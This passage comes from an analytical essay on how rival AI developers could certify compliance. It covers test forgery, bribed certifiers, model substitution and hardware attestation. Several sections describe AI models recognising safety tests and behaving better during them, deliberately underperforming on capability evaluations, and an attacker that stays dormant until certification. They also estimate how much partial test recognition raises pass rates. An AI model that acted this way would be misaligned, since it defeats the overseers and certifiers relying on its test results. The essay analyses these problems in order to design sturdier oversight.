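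The assumption that bigger lies cost more is doubtful for software, because a program that recognises a test may cost about the same whether it hides a small fault or a terrible one. Suppose the disguise is perfect, so that a forger passes as often as an honest developer (f = s). The deterrence and participation conditions can then both hold only if forging costs at least as much as complying. With k = 5 and c = 40, no level of difficulty or penalty for failing will both attract honest developers and keep forgers away.

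The certifier can do better if it can both measure quality and detect faking. Perez-Richet and Skreta model a receiver that learns the applicant's policy on faking, but not whether a particular result is fake. Suppose that 30% of applicants comply, a wrong approval does as much harm as a right one does good, and faking is free. A test with three results then works as follows.

| True quality | Clear pass | Borderline | Fail |
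|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Non-compliant | 0 | 1/7 | 6/7 |

If nobody fakes, compliant and non-compliant applicants are equally common among the borderline results, so the receiver is just willing to approve them. Any faking raises the non-compliant share of that group, and the receiver rejects it. An applicant with a policy of faking would gain some clear passes but lose all its borderline approvals, and in this example it can at best break even. The receiver approves all compliant applicants and one in seven non-compliant ones. If it couldn't detect faking, it would learn nothing from the test.

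A receiver that could commit to rejecting any applicant whose policy is to fake would do better still, and would sort applicants perfectly. Birch could write such a rule into its agreement with Alder, so that evidence of tampering voids the certificate even if the model might have passed honestly. The calculation assumes that faking is always detected, which is optimistic for any real certifier.

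### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three closed families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google). Because the researchers asked the models directly, the scores indicate how well models can recognise tests, not how often they notice them unprompted or act on that recognition.

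*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the finding to the laboratory Neo Research and lists Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models.

Even partial recognition of test prompts can greatly increase the chance that an unsafe model passes. Suppose a model has a harm rate of 1 in 100 in ordinary use, behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test prompt, and recognises 80% of them. Its harm rate in the test is 1 in 500. If a test has 299 prompts and allows no harmful responses, the model has a 55% chance of passing, compared with 5% if it recognised none of the prompts. The certifier can compensate by using five times as many prompts if the model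 recognises each one independently, but more prompts won't help if one clue gives away the whole test.

The evidence on whether models behave better when they recognise a test is mixed. In November 2026, peralice gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to take an illegitimate shortcut (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). It took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, and in 7% after peralice added a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. A model that takes the shortcut 34% of the time would almost never get through 20 independent attempts without taking it, but at a rate of 7% it would do so about 23% of the time. The experiment took a couple of days, the comparison used only one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

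A larger comparison at OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar real programming sessions. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions. Yet all six did worse in the test than in the real sessions, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

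The models' beliefs about what the test measured seem to have mattered more. They succeeded in 61.3% of the runs where they correctly inferred that the aim was to respect warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought it was to resist malicious instructions. The tests were matched to real sessions only approximately, and six models is a small sample. But if the pattern is general, an unrealistic test can fail honest developers as well as pass dishonest ones, because a model that misunderstands the test may ignore a warning it would otherwise have respected. A developer that knew what the certifier was measuring would have an advantage unrelated to safety.

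Anthropic has looked for the effect inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. A certifier can't correct f for an effect of unknown size and direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites a case where an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. That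 was probably the right decision, since the evaluator would have been certifying more than it knew.

A developer could also create the problem on purpose. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting the model's internal activity, they could then make it behave in the test as it did with users. A certifier would need access to the model's internals to do the same. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic warned in its 2026 risk report that people could instruct a model to underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, or that a model might do so on its own. Either would undermine any certificate stating that a model was too weak to be dangerous.

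If Alder never intended its model to recognise tests, it may hold a false certificate without knowing. A penalty won't deter an unintended forgery, but it might persuade Alder to check more carefully before applying.

More realistic tests help, and Anthropic now builds some from records of real internal work. But according to Infobae, OpenAI warns that a setting realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so a certifier can't measure f once and rely on the figure for years. The certifier could also run the same tasks with and without an obvious sign of testing, as peralice did. A large difference would be a reason to withhold the certificate, but a small one would be less conclusive, since the model might have recognised the test both times.

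### Testing the wrong model

Alder may be able to cheat more easily by submitting a different model. If it still has an old, safe model, it can send that to the certifier and use the new one itself. The forging cost is close to zero, and f is as high as the old model's honest pass rate. Substitution can also happen innocently, because developers often change a model between outside testing and release.

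*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses how governments could prevent this. It mainly proposes running the evaluation in a protected part of a chip that allows only code both sides have approved. The chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or the code that runs it, and signs the hash with a private key. When the developer later uses the model, another chip produces a second signed hash, and an inspector compares the two. The inspector never has to see the weights, which matters to Alder if Birch might obtain them.

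An exact match is too strict if Alder makes harmless updates every week. For that case, Scher and Thiergart suggest tamper-evident records of each change, which could show that the model in use differs only slightly from the one the certifier tested. Small changes aren't necessarily safe, so the agreement would have to specify which ones require a new test. Inspectors could also rerun part of the training and check that it produces the same weights, which would tie the certificate to the model Alder declared it was training.

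Other checks need less new technology. An evaluator can repeat the test through the service that customers use and see whether the model performs similarly, but this won't catch a model that Alder keeps for its own research. Inspectors can watch Alder's staff run an evaluation, though they may not be sure they are seeing the right model, and their access creates a security risk. Intelligence agencies might notice that a country was using much more capable AI than it had submitted for testing. But Scher and Thiergart think this would be hard to detect if the country used the AI for hacking or for AI research, which is the use Birch would worry about.

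Some researchers think comparing hashes is nearly solved in principle, but they doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined government. Even a perfect comparison would prove only that the model tested is the same as the model in use. A model that recognises tests and behaves differently during them would still pass, because its weights are the same in both settings.

### Waiting for the certificate

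A forger can also behave well until it has the certificate. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) analyses an attacker that can interfere with an AI system but leaves it alone until the evaluator certifies it. Until then, the evaluator sees what it would see if there were no attacker, so the system passes any test exactly as often as an uncompromised one.

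Suppose the certificate allows T further uses without inspection. If the harm rate is h normally and h₁ when the attacker is active, the attacker can cause at least

T·(h₁ − h)·s

extra harmful events on average. With T = 40, h = 0.225, h₁ = 0.9 and s = 0.95, that is about 26. A stricter test reduces the number only by certifying fewer honest systems. A longer test postpones the harm, but the attacker can still do as much damage during the 40 uses that follow.

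The attacker doesn't need to know exactly when certification happens. In one of Singh's experiments, an AI controller instructed to cause harm received only unreliable hints about the timing. On average, it put the probability that certification had already happened at 7% during the assessment and 74% afterwards, and it interfered mostly in the later period.

Singh's monitor kept counting harmful events after certification and permanently withdrew the certificate when the evidence against the system became strong enough. This reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks against an attacker that could see the monitor's rule and running total. Some of the reduction came from stopping the system, which also prevented it from completing legitimate tasks. The experiments used simulated robots and software assistants, but the argument about waiting applies to any test that ends when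 the certifier signs.

Singh's attacker may be an outsider attacking the developer. Between rivals, the developer itself could be the one who waits. Alder, for example, might really delay its training run until the certifier has inspected its data centres, then start it the next day.

Alder loses something by waiting, because it has to comply until the certificate arrives. If it would lose 40 from a six-month pause and the certifier inspects only once, after one month, it loses about 7 by waiting. If inspections continue throughout the six months, Alder has to lose nearly the whole 40 to pass them all, so forging saves it little compared with complying. Inspections would be weaker if Alder knew the dates in advance, since it could train between visits and stop in time for each one.

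## Who pays the certifier, and when it can be bought

A developer that can't fool a test may still be able to buy the result. More prompts, better-hidden questions and surprise inspections don't help Birch if the certifier has already agreed on what to report.

### What a certifier has to lose

Suppose a certifier makes a profit of F a year and will go on making it for as long as its audience trusts it. It values a dollar next year at δ dollars today, where δ, its discount factor, is below 1. If it sells one false certificate and everyone finds out, it loses F next year, F the year after that, and so on. In today's money the loss comes to

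δF + δ²F + δ³F + … = δF/(1 − δ).

A certifier that cares only about money will refuse any bribe smaller than this and accept any larger one. A forger will pay up to V, the value of the mark. With F = $20 million and δ = 0.9, the certifier's future is worth $180 million, so it would turn down $100 million. But if a false mark is worth $1 billion to Alder, Alder can offer $300 million, which would leave Alder with a net gain of $700 million and the certifier with a net gain of $120 million.

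*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) models when a certifier will refuse bribes. A new producer arrives each period with a product whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Only the producer knows the quality, and buyers pay what they expect it to be. If an honest certifier charges a fee of p, producers with quality above 2p buy a certificate, and the rest sell uncertified at a price of p. The certifier can also offer to certify any product as perfect in return for a bribe. A producer with a poor product would pay up to 1 − p for that, since a perfect product sells for 1 and an uncertified one for p. Buyers discover the true quality once they use the product, and they never again trust a certifier that has lied. The certifier therefore stays honest if its future profits are worth at least as much to it as the bribe.

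A bribe may be worth less to the certifier than it costs the producer, because the two have to disguise it. Strausz represents this by multiplying the bribe by a factor λ of at most 1. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's false accounts, allegedly received lucrative side contracts instead of cash, which would put λ below 1. Producers can also fake approval without bribing anyone. Sony Pictures invented favourable reviews of its own films, attributed them to a real newspaper, and paid a fine of $325,000 in 2002. Certifiers can also cheat to save themselves work. In the same year, the German government recalled the meat of 26,000 cattle after it emerged that a laboratory had carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for mad cow disease, mainly to cut its costs.

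Strausz assumes that buyers always find out when a certifier takes a bribe. If the chance of exposure is only r, the certifier expects to lose r times as much, so it needs a larger profit to stay honest. The table gives the yearly profit that would keep a certifier from selling a mark worth $1 billion.

| Discount factor (δ) | Profit needed if exposure is certain | Profit needed if exposure has a 1 in 4 chance |
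|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | $53 million | $211 million |
| 0.9 | $111 million | $444 million |
| 0.8 | $250 million | $1,000 million |

The right-hand column is probably closer to Alder's case, because Birch may never learn about a model that Alder keeps for its own use. The discount factor must also account for the chance that the certifier's business ends for some other reason. If the agreement between Alder and Birch has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, δ falls from 0.9 to 0.81, and a profit of $20 million a year is worth only $85 million. An evaluator that expects AI to transform its field within a few years has little future profit to protect.

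Replacing one large certificate with weekly ones makes forgery harder if the forger must fool a different test each week. It does much less to prevent bribery, because a certifier that sells one false certificate can sell the rest in the same deal.

### One certifier or several

In Strausz's model, honest certification requires high fees, sometimes higher than a monopolist would otherwise choose. If inspections cost nothing and λ is 1, a monopolist would like to charge 0.25, and at that fee it stays honest if δ is at least 0.857. At a fee of 0.293, δ only has to be at least 0.854, although the monopolist's profit is slightly lower. The higher fee leaves better products among the uncertified ones, which raises their price and reduces what a bad producer gains from a false certificate. The difference in δ is tiny here, and the effect may not apply to Alder, because the value of Birch's waiting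 doesn't depend on the certifier's fee. In both cases, though, a certifier that earns almost nothing on each job is cheap to buy.

In the model, a single certifier is also easier to keep honest than several. If two share the work equally, each has half as much to lose, and at a fee of 0.293 each needs a δ of at least 0.921 to stay honest. Price competition pushes the fee down to the lowest level at which buyers can trust a certificate, and at that level only a certifier with the whole market has enough to lose.

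Strausz uses the same idea to explain why outside certifiers exist. A certifier collects fees from many producers and puts all of that income at risk if it lies for any one of them, while a producer that vouches for its own product risks only its own future sales. If ten producers take turns selling, each needs a δ of at least 0.960 before buyers can trust its word, but a shared certifier needs only 0.854. With just two producers, as with Alder and Birch, each needs only 0.816, so the outside certifier is easier to corrupt. A certifier that works only for Alder and Birch may not have enough repeat business to stay honest, so it would be safer to use one with many other clients who would hear about a lie and leave.

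Asking several certifiers to sign doesn't raise the total bribe needed if they divide the same fees. Three certifiers that each make a third of $20 million would each refuse anything under $60 million, so buying all three would still cost $180 million. Extra signatures help if some certifiers would refuse any bribe or report the offer. If each certifier independently has an even chance of doing so, Alder has only a one in eight chance of being able to buy all three.

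Another possible defence is a vaguer certificate. Pollrich and Wagner argue in *Informational opacity and honest certification* that a certifier reduces the threat of bribery by revealing less precise information, which limits the feasible bribes. A rating of "adequate or better" presumably sells for less than a rating of "perfect". But Birch is only deciding whether to wait, so even a plain pass could be worth the full V to Alder.

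### Evaluators that don't work for profit

F stands for profit, not income. If an evaluator takes in $20 million a year and spends all of it, its F is zero, and the formula implies that it would sell its signature for almost anything. That is clearly wrong for some AI evaluators. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, is funded mainly by donations and has said that it doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations. Its staff presumably want to keep doing the work, and they would lose that chance if they lied. Still, the companies whose models METR tests could easily afford to buy an evaluator. METR's share of a 2024 grant from the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding programme, was about $17 million, while those companies have revenues in the billions.

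*Honest versus Misleading Certification* models a certifier that cares about both its own revenue and the welfare of society. The more weight it puts on revenue, the stronger its incentive to mislead. Being a non-profit weakens that incentive, because a non-profit can't distribute a bribe to shareholders. Suppose a non-profit evaluator values its future work as highly as a profit of $20 million a year, but values each extra dollar in its accounts at only ten cents. It would refuse a bribe of $1 billion, because the bribe is worth $100 million to it and the future work it would put at risk is worth $180 million.

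But Alder can pay the analyst who writes the report instead of the organisation, perhaps by offering a very good job a year later. An analyst who would lose $400,000 a year has only $3.6 million at stake at a δ of 0.9. The relevant figure is therefore the smallest amount that anyone able to change the result stands to lose. Keeping the raw results and having colleagues check them, so that no single person can change the outcome, may protect Birch more than the evaluator's charter does.

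A mission can bias an evaluator too. Someone who took the job out of fear of an AI race may be tempted to overlook what looks like a minor breach by Alder, knowing that a failing result could set Birch racing. Birch would be just as misled as if Alder had bribed the evaluator. An unpaid evaluator can still depend on the developer for access to its models, on terms the developer may control.

### When the audience pays

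Charging the audience instead of the applicant for certification, which seems natural, also changes what the audience can learn from the certificate. *Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) compares the two arrangements, assuming the certifier is honest in both.

Suppose a product is worth 10 to a buyer if it is good and 2 if it is bad. A good one costs 6 to make and a bad one costs nothing. If three in ten sellers have the good version, the average product is worth 4.4, so without certification the sellers of good products leave the market.

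When the seller decides whether to pay for a certificate, the certificate acts as a signal of quality. A good seller will buy one at any fee up to 4, and a bad seller won't. The buyer pays 10 for a certified product and 2 for an uncertified one. She learns as much from a missing certificate as from a certificate, since a good seller would have bought one.

When the buyer decides whether to order a test, certification works as an inspection, and she learns nothing from a test she doesn't order. A good seller asks a high price, a bad seller sometimes asks the same price, and the buyer orders a test some of the time. The same pattern arises in Birch's spot checks, and some bad products always get through. The certifier's interests also conflict with the buyer's, because buyers order tests when they are unsure, so the certifier earns the most by setting the fee that leaves them most uncertain.

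Stahl and Strausz conclude that commercial certifiers should charge sellers, as most do. In the car industry, suppliers request about 80% of the tests on parts. Stahl and Strausz accept that bribery could overturn their conclusion, but only if it is significantly worse when sellers pay. They also make an exception for subsidised testers, which can charge buyers less than a test costs. Stiftung Warentest, a German consumer organisation, sells its results to the public and receives about €3.5 million in government money on top of sales of about €39.5 million. It used to order products for testing from manufacturers, but began buying them in shops after it found that manufacturers had tampered with the samples.

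Birch doesn't quite fit either arrangement. A shopper can have a kettle tested without asking the manufacturer, but Birch can't send anyone into Alder's data centres unless Alder agrees. Birch can offer to pay for an inspection by a certifier of its choice, which stops Alder from picking a friendly one. If Alder refuses, Birch learns something, but less than the buyer in the example, because Alder may only be guarding its secrets.

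But Birch isn't neutral. Stahl and Strausz point out that the buyer and seller may both want to bribe the certifier, for opposite results. Birch might want Alder to fail, either to embarrass a competitor or to have an excuse to race, and it might want the certifier to report details of Alder's methods. Alder would have good reason to distrust a certifier that Birch pays.

If two rival developers rely on each other's certificates, they could pay a certifier jointly. Each would then have a reason to object if the certifier went easy on the other. This works only while rivals are the main audience for the certificates. If the certificates also reassure customers and governments, both developers may prefer a lenient certifier.

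### Shopping for a lenient certifier

When applicants can choose their certifier, they may not need to bribe it, because leniency already brings it business. *Two-sided reputation in certification markets* (Bouvard and Levy, 2013) models a certifier that passes every good product and catches bad ones with a probability that depends on its accuracy. Applicants pay a fixed fee in advance, whatever the result. Nobody applies to a certifier known to be useless, because its certificate doesn't raise a product's price. A certifier known to be extremely accurate attracts only good sellers. The certifier earns the most with a reputation in between, because bad sellers also apply when they think their chance of passing justifies the fee.

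If a certificate is worth 10 to a bad seller and applying costs 1, bad sellers apply only if they pass more than 10% of the time. If three in ten sellers are good, a certifier that raises its detection rate from 89% to 91% loses seven tenths of its customers, because the bad sellers stop applying. A certifier with a very strict reputation therefore has a reason to relax its standards, even without a bribe. Bouvard and Levy quote a former senior vice-president of the rating agency Moody's, who said its management had set out to replace a culture of getting ratings right with a "business-friendly" one.

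Before 2008, a significant part of the rating agencies' fees depended on giving a favourable rating. The three main agencies then agreed with New York's attorney general to charge in advance. The certifier in the model is also paid in advance and still has a reason to be lax, so the reform probably removed only part of the problem.

The effect of competition between certifiers depends on how many certificates a seller can hold. If each seller can hold only one, good sellers choose the most accurate certifier, and bad sellers have to follow because a certificate is worthless unless good sellers hold it too. Competition then makes certifiers stricter. If sellers can cheaply hold two, everyone who applies to one certifier applies to both, so the certifiers no longer compete for clients. Each becomes laxer, because having to pass both tests would otherwise deter bad sellers from applying.

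Studies of credit ratings suggest that such pressures are real. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (Shapiro and Vu, 2025) cites Becker and Milbourn's finding that bond ratings became less accurate when competition between agencies increased. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes Strobl and Xia's comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

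Even honest applicants may not want an accurate test. Shapiro and Vu study two competing sellers who each know their own product's quality and can pay to have it tested. The test gives the true quality with probability α and otherwise gives a random value from the range of possible qualities. Each seller decides whether to publish the result, and then both set prices. If both products have a quality of 90, an accurate test gives them identical certificates, and a price war wipes out their profits. A noisy test might rate one at 95 and the other at 85, so the products appear to differ and the seller with the higher rating can charge more.

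In their theory, an accurate test is still more profitable for sellers, because noise also makes buyers trust all certificates less. A noisy test can be more profitable if buyers are loss-averse, meaning that they mind a disappointing product more than its lower value alone would justify. Shapiro and Vu then ran laboratory markets with no test, an accurate test or a noisy one. Sellers made more money with the noisy test than with the accurate one under most fees and levels of accuracy. The gain was modest when quality ranged from 50 to 100 and sizeable when it ranged only from 80 to 100. The gap arose partly because sellers bought too many accurate tests, but it remained when fees were excluded.

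Alder and Birch don't sell anything to each other, so their agreement doesn't cover the price war. But they do compete for customers. If they also advertise with the same safety certificates, an industry of fairly similar developers might be content with a test that sorts them partly at random.

The sellers in that experiment could also withhold bad results, which is the main reason shopping for a certifier makes certificates less informative. Suppose Alder hasn't complied and applies to five certifiers, each of which independently passes 30% of forgers. It has an 83% chance of getting at least one certificate. An honest developer that applies to all five and passes each test 90% of the time is almost certain to get one. If Birch sees only that Alder holds a certificate, Birch's odds that Alder has complied rise by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 3 if Alder could have applied only once.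 Birch can prevent this by naming one certifier in advance, or by accepting a certificate only if Alder registered every application before the test began.

### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that payment affects honesty comes from an experiment with polluting factories. In the western Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential had to submit an annual emissions audit, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. The state regulator certified the audit teams and re-examined them every two years. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors can't have been taking all the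 measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the arrangement for a random half of 473 plants over two years. The researchers assigned an auditor to each of these plants at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

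Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. Auditors under that system had reported 93% of plants within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% over it when they repeated the readings. Almost three quarters of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where a false reading would presumably attract the least attention.

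| All pollutants | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to repeat visits | 44% | 39% |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Approximate false pass rate (f) | 65% | 14% |

The last row divides the second by the first. It is a rough figure, because it assumes that auditors never reported a clean plant as dirty. The new system cut false reports by about 80%. The plants responded as well. Their pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest ones, which had the most to fear from an accurate report. (The regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study.)

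In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and the same firm reported more truthfully when the central fund paid it, so better auditors don't explain the improvement. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who had been inventing readings would spend about 26,000 rupees more to do the job properly. The average fee rose by only 21,000, so the extra money wasn't simply a reward for honesty.

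The experiment can't show which part of the package mattered most, because every treated plant got all of it. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Repeat visits do little if a plant can still hire the auditor with the most lenient reputation. Random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work. Even with a higher fee, a plant can privately pay the auditor more if nobody checks the readings. They do have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus itself helped.

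Some false reporting continued under the new system. Of the auditors' particle readings, 39% still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings. About three in ten plants in each group submitted no audit in a given year. The sums involved were also small, and although a plant could lose its electricity supply, none stood to gain anything comparable to a decisive lead in AI.

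### Seals and security reports

Certificates for online businesses have had similar trouble. In the study mentioned earlier, Edelman found that websites with TRUSTe's privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without it. In 2014 TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle charges by the US Federal Trade Commission that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly re-examinations it had promised between 2006 and 2013. The commission also objected that some client websites still described TRUSTe as a non-profit after it became a commercial company in 2008.

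Delve, an American startup, stood between applicants and their auditors. It sells software that helps companies prepare for security audits, including SOC 2, a widely used report on how well an organisation protects its systems and data. In March 2026 an anonymous writer called DeepDelver, who claimed to be a former customer, accused it of fraud. According to Blasting News' *Delve sotto accusa per 'fake compliance'* (2026), DeepDelver alleged that Delve had fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests that never took place, and that auditors' signatures were already on the reports. DeepDelver also claimed that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were almost identical apart from the client's name, logo and signature, and that two of the audit firms were fronts for a single group in India.

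Delve denies this. It says that it doesn't issue certificates, only collects information for independent auditors, and that customers choose their own auditor. In April its founders called the accusations a smear campaign that relied on stolen and misrepresented data, according to Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*. They said that policy templates were standard across the industry, but admitted that the company had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standard. They offered customers free repeat audits from a new group of auditors. Y Combinator, the startup programme that had backed Delve, parted ways with it.

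The Turkish newspaper Sözcü reported in *ABD, 22 yaşındaki Selin'i konuşuyor! Türkiye'nin gururu olmuştu, soruşturma başlatıldı* that the US Justice Department had opened an investigation. Even if the report is right, the central accusations remain unproven.

Whatever the truth about Delve, a customer who receives one SOC 2 report can't tell whether hundreds of others have the same wording, while someone who holds all of them could notice in an afternoon. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, advises readers to be curious when dozens or hundreds of organisations all report no incidents. Birch would be more likely to catch a lazy certifier if it could read the certifier's reports on every developer, with the secrets removed. Similar wording wouldn't prove anything by itself, since honest auditors use templates too, but Birch would know where to ask for the underlying evidence.

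### Making an AI certifier harder to buy

The most familiar remedy is accreditation, in which a higher body examines certifiers and licenses those that meet its standard. A public registry is a lighter version. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, provides for a state website where AI auditors enrol and the public can report their misconduct. Either measure would let Birch rule out a certifier that Alder had just invented, and would give certifiers more to lose by lying if they could be removed from the list.

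Licensing auditors was not enough in Gujarat. The auditors there had licences and the required qualifications, and they risked losing both their certification and their audit work for other clients, yet they passed about two thirds of the readings that should have failed. A list of approved auditors is much more useful when someone other than the applicant chooses from it.

An independent office could draw Alder's evaluator at random after Alder applies. Evaluators would then no longer win work by being known as lenient, and Alder wouldn't know in advance whom to befriend. But Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, whereas few organisations can test the most advanced AI models. If only three are on the list, Alder can befriend all three. Random assignment also can't prevent an offer made after the draw, so the evaluator still needs to have enough to lose that it would refuse.

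A common fund could pay the evaluator. Developers would pay a fixed levy into it in advance, and none of them could reduce the levy by complaining about a result. On the earlier figures, the evaluator would need a profit of about $111 million a year to protect a mark worth $1 billion if exposure is certain. Split among four developers, that is about $28 million each, on top of what the tests cost. If a lie has only a one in four chance of coming out, each would have to pay four times as much. Companies that are considering a six-month delay might accept such sums, but an evaluator with that much income would have a strong interest in keeping the scheme alive and might hesitate to report a breach that would end it. Guaranteeing its income for some years after a collapse would make it less reluctant to report one.

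Strausz warns that the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, the 2002 American law that separated auditing from consulting after the Enron scandal, could make auditors easier to bribe because it reduces the future profits they would lose by lying. But the law also blocks a convenient way to disguise a bribe, so it could make bribery easier or harder overall. An AI evaluator faces the same choice if a developer offers it consulting work. A ban on such work would be safer for Birch if the fund made up the lost income.

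Repeat visits make exposure more likely, which raises the price of a bribe. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests on the same model, and the fund could pay evaluators according to how closely the results agree. But both teams could agree on a wrong result. If Alder's model recognises tests and behaves well in all of them, both teams will pass it and collect the bonus.

Paying evaluators to find planted faults would avoid this. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which the employer secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it. The office in charge of the fund could occasionally submit a deliberately unsafe model, disguised as an ordinary application, and pay a large bonus to an evaluator that failed it. An evaluator that passed everything would soon stop getting work. The office would also learn roughly how often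 each evaluator misses a fault, though only for the kinds of fault it planted. To catch bribed evaluators as well as careless ones, the office would also have to secretly offer bribes with some of the models it plants.

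## Attestations signed by hardware and proofs of computation

If Alder's computers could sign a reliable statement of what they were running, Birch would depend less on the word of a certifier, who could be bribed. Birch would still have to trust the people who made the chips and the people who control the building where the chips are kept.

### How remote attestation works

Many recent server chips contain a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected area that the rest of the machine is not supposed to be able to read or alter. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) explains that an enclave separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer whose data it processes. The chip can also sign an attestation that it ran the program the customer chose.

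Suppose Alder and Birch agree on a program that logs every job on Alder's servers. Birch can check remotely that a server is running that program.

1. The chip's maker puts a secret signing key in the chip and records the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures but not to produce them.
2. When Alder starts the program, the chip computes the program's hash, or fingerprint, which engineers call the measurement.
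3. Birch sends the server a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the hash and the challenge together and returns them.
5. Birch checks the signature against the maker's records, the hash against that of the agreed program, and the number against the one it sent.

The challenge stops Alder from reusing Monday's reply on Friday, after replacing the program. The maker's records stop Alder from inventing a key of its own and let Birch reject chips with known flaws.

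A hash is useful only if Birch knows what the hashed program does. Ideally, Birch would read the source code, build the program itself and get the same hash. Commercial systems often don't allow this. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an overview by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, reports that Google publishes the start-up software for its protected cloud machines but not the source code. Microsoft publishes the source code of a comparable component, but outsiders can't confirm that the running copy was built from it. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) says that Nvidia's protection for its AI chips is proprietary and that researchers have few detailed specifications to work from. Because outsiders struggle to study such systems, Birch can hardly estimate their false pass rates.

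### What the signature leaves open

A valid reply proves that a key in the maker's records signed this hash after Birch sent its challenge. If the key has never left its chip, the agreed program was loaded on that chip.

The program may still be useless, for instance if it logs only large jobs and Alder splits its run into small ones.

The reply also doesn't show who owns the machine. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, 2026) point out that a customer can't tell from attestation alone whether a machine belongs to the cloud company that claims to be running it. The reply doesn't show where the machine is either, though a chip could help establish that by answering signals from servers in known places. Nothing travels faster than light, so an answer that reaches a server within a thousandth of a second of its signal must have come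 from within 150 kilometres. But Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the chip's key could fake its location, presumably by answering from another machine near the servers.

The most serious gap is that Alder may have other machines. For the known ones, Scher and Thiergart suggest compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, lets a verifier check it, and shows that too few chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) are left over for a forbidden run. If Alder has 10,000 chips, it has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the forbidden run would take 1 million, Alder has to account for more than 6.2 million, or about 86% of the total.

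But if Alder also has 2,000 chips in a warehouse that Birch doesn't know about, they provide another 1.44 million chip-hours a month. That is enough for the forbidden run, even if Alder accounts honestly for its other 10,000 chips. Signatures from the declared chips can't reveal the hidden ones, so the chips have to be counted some other way. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow. Inspectors would count the chips on arrival and install cameras to make sure that none left.

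### Auditing a model inside an enclave

Attestation is better suited to proving what happened on a particular machine. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test an AI model when the developer won't reveal the model and the auditor won't reveal the questions.

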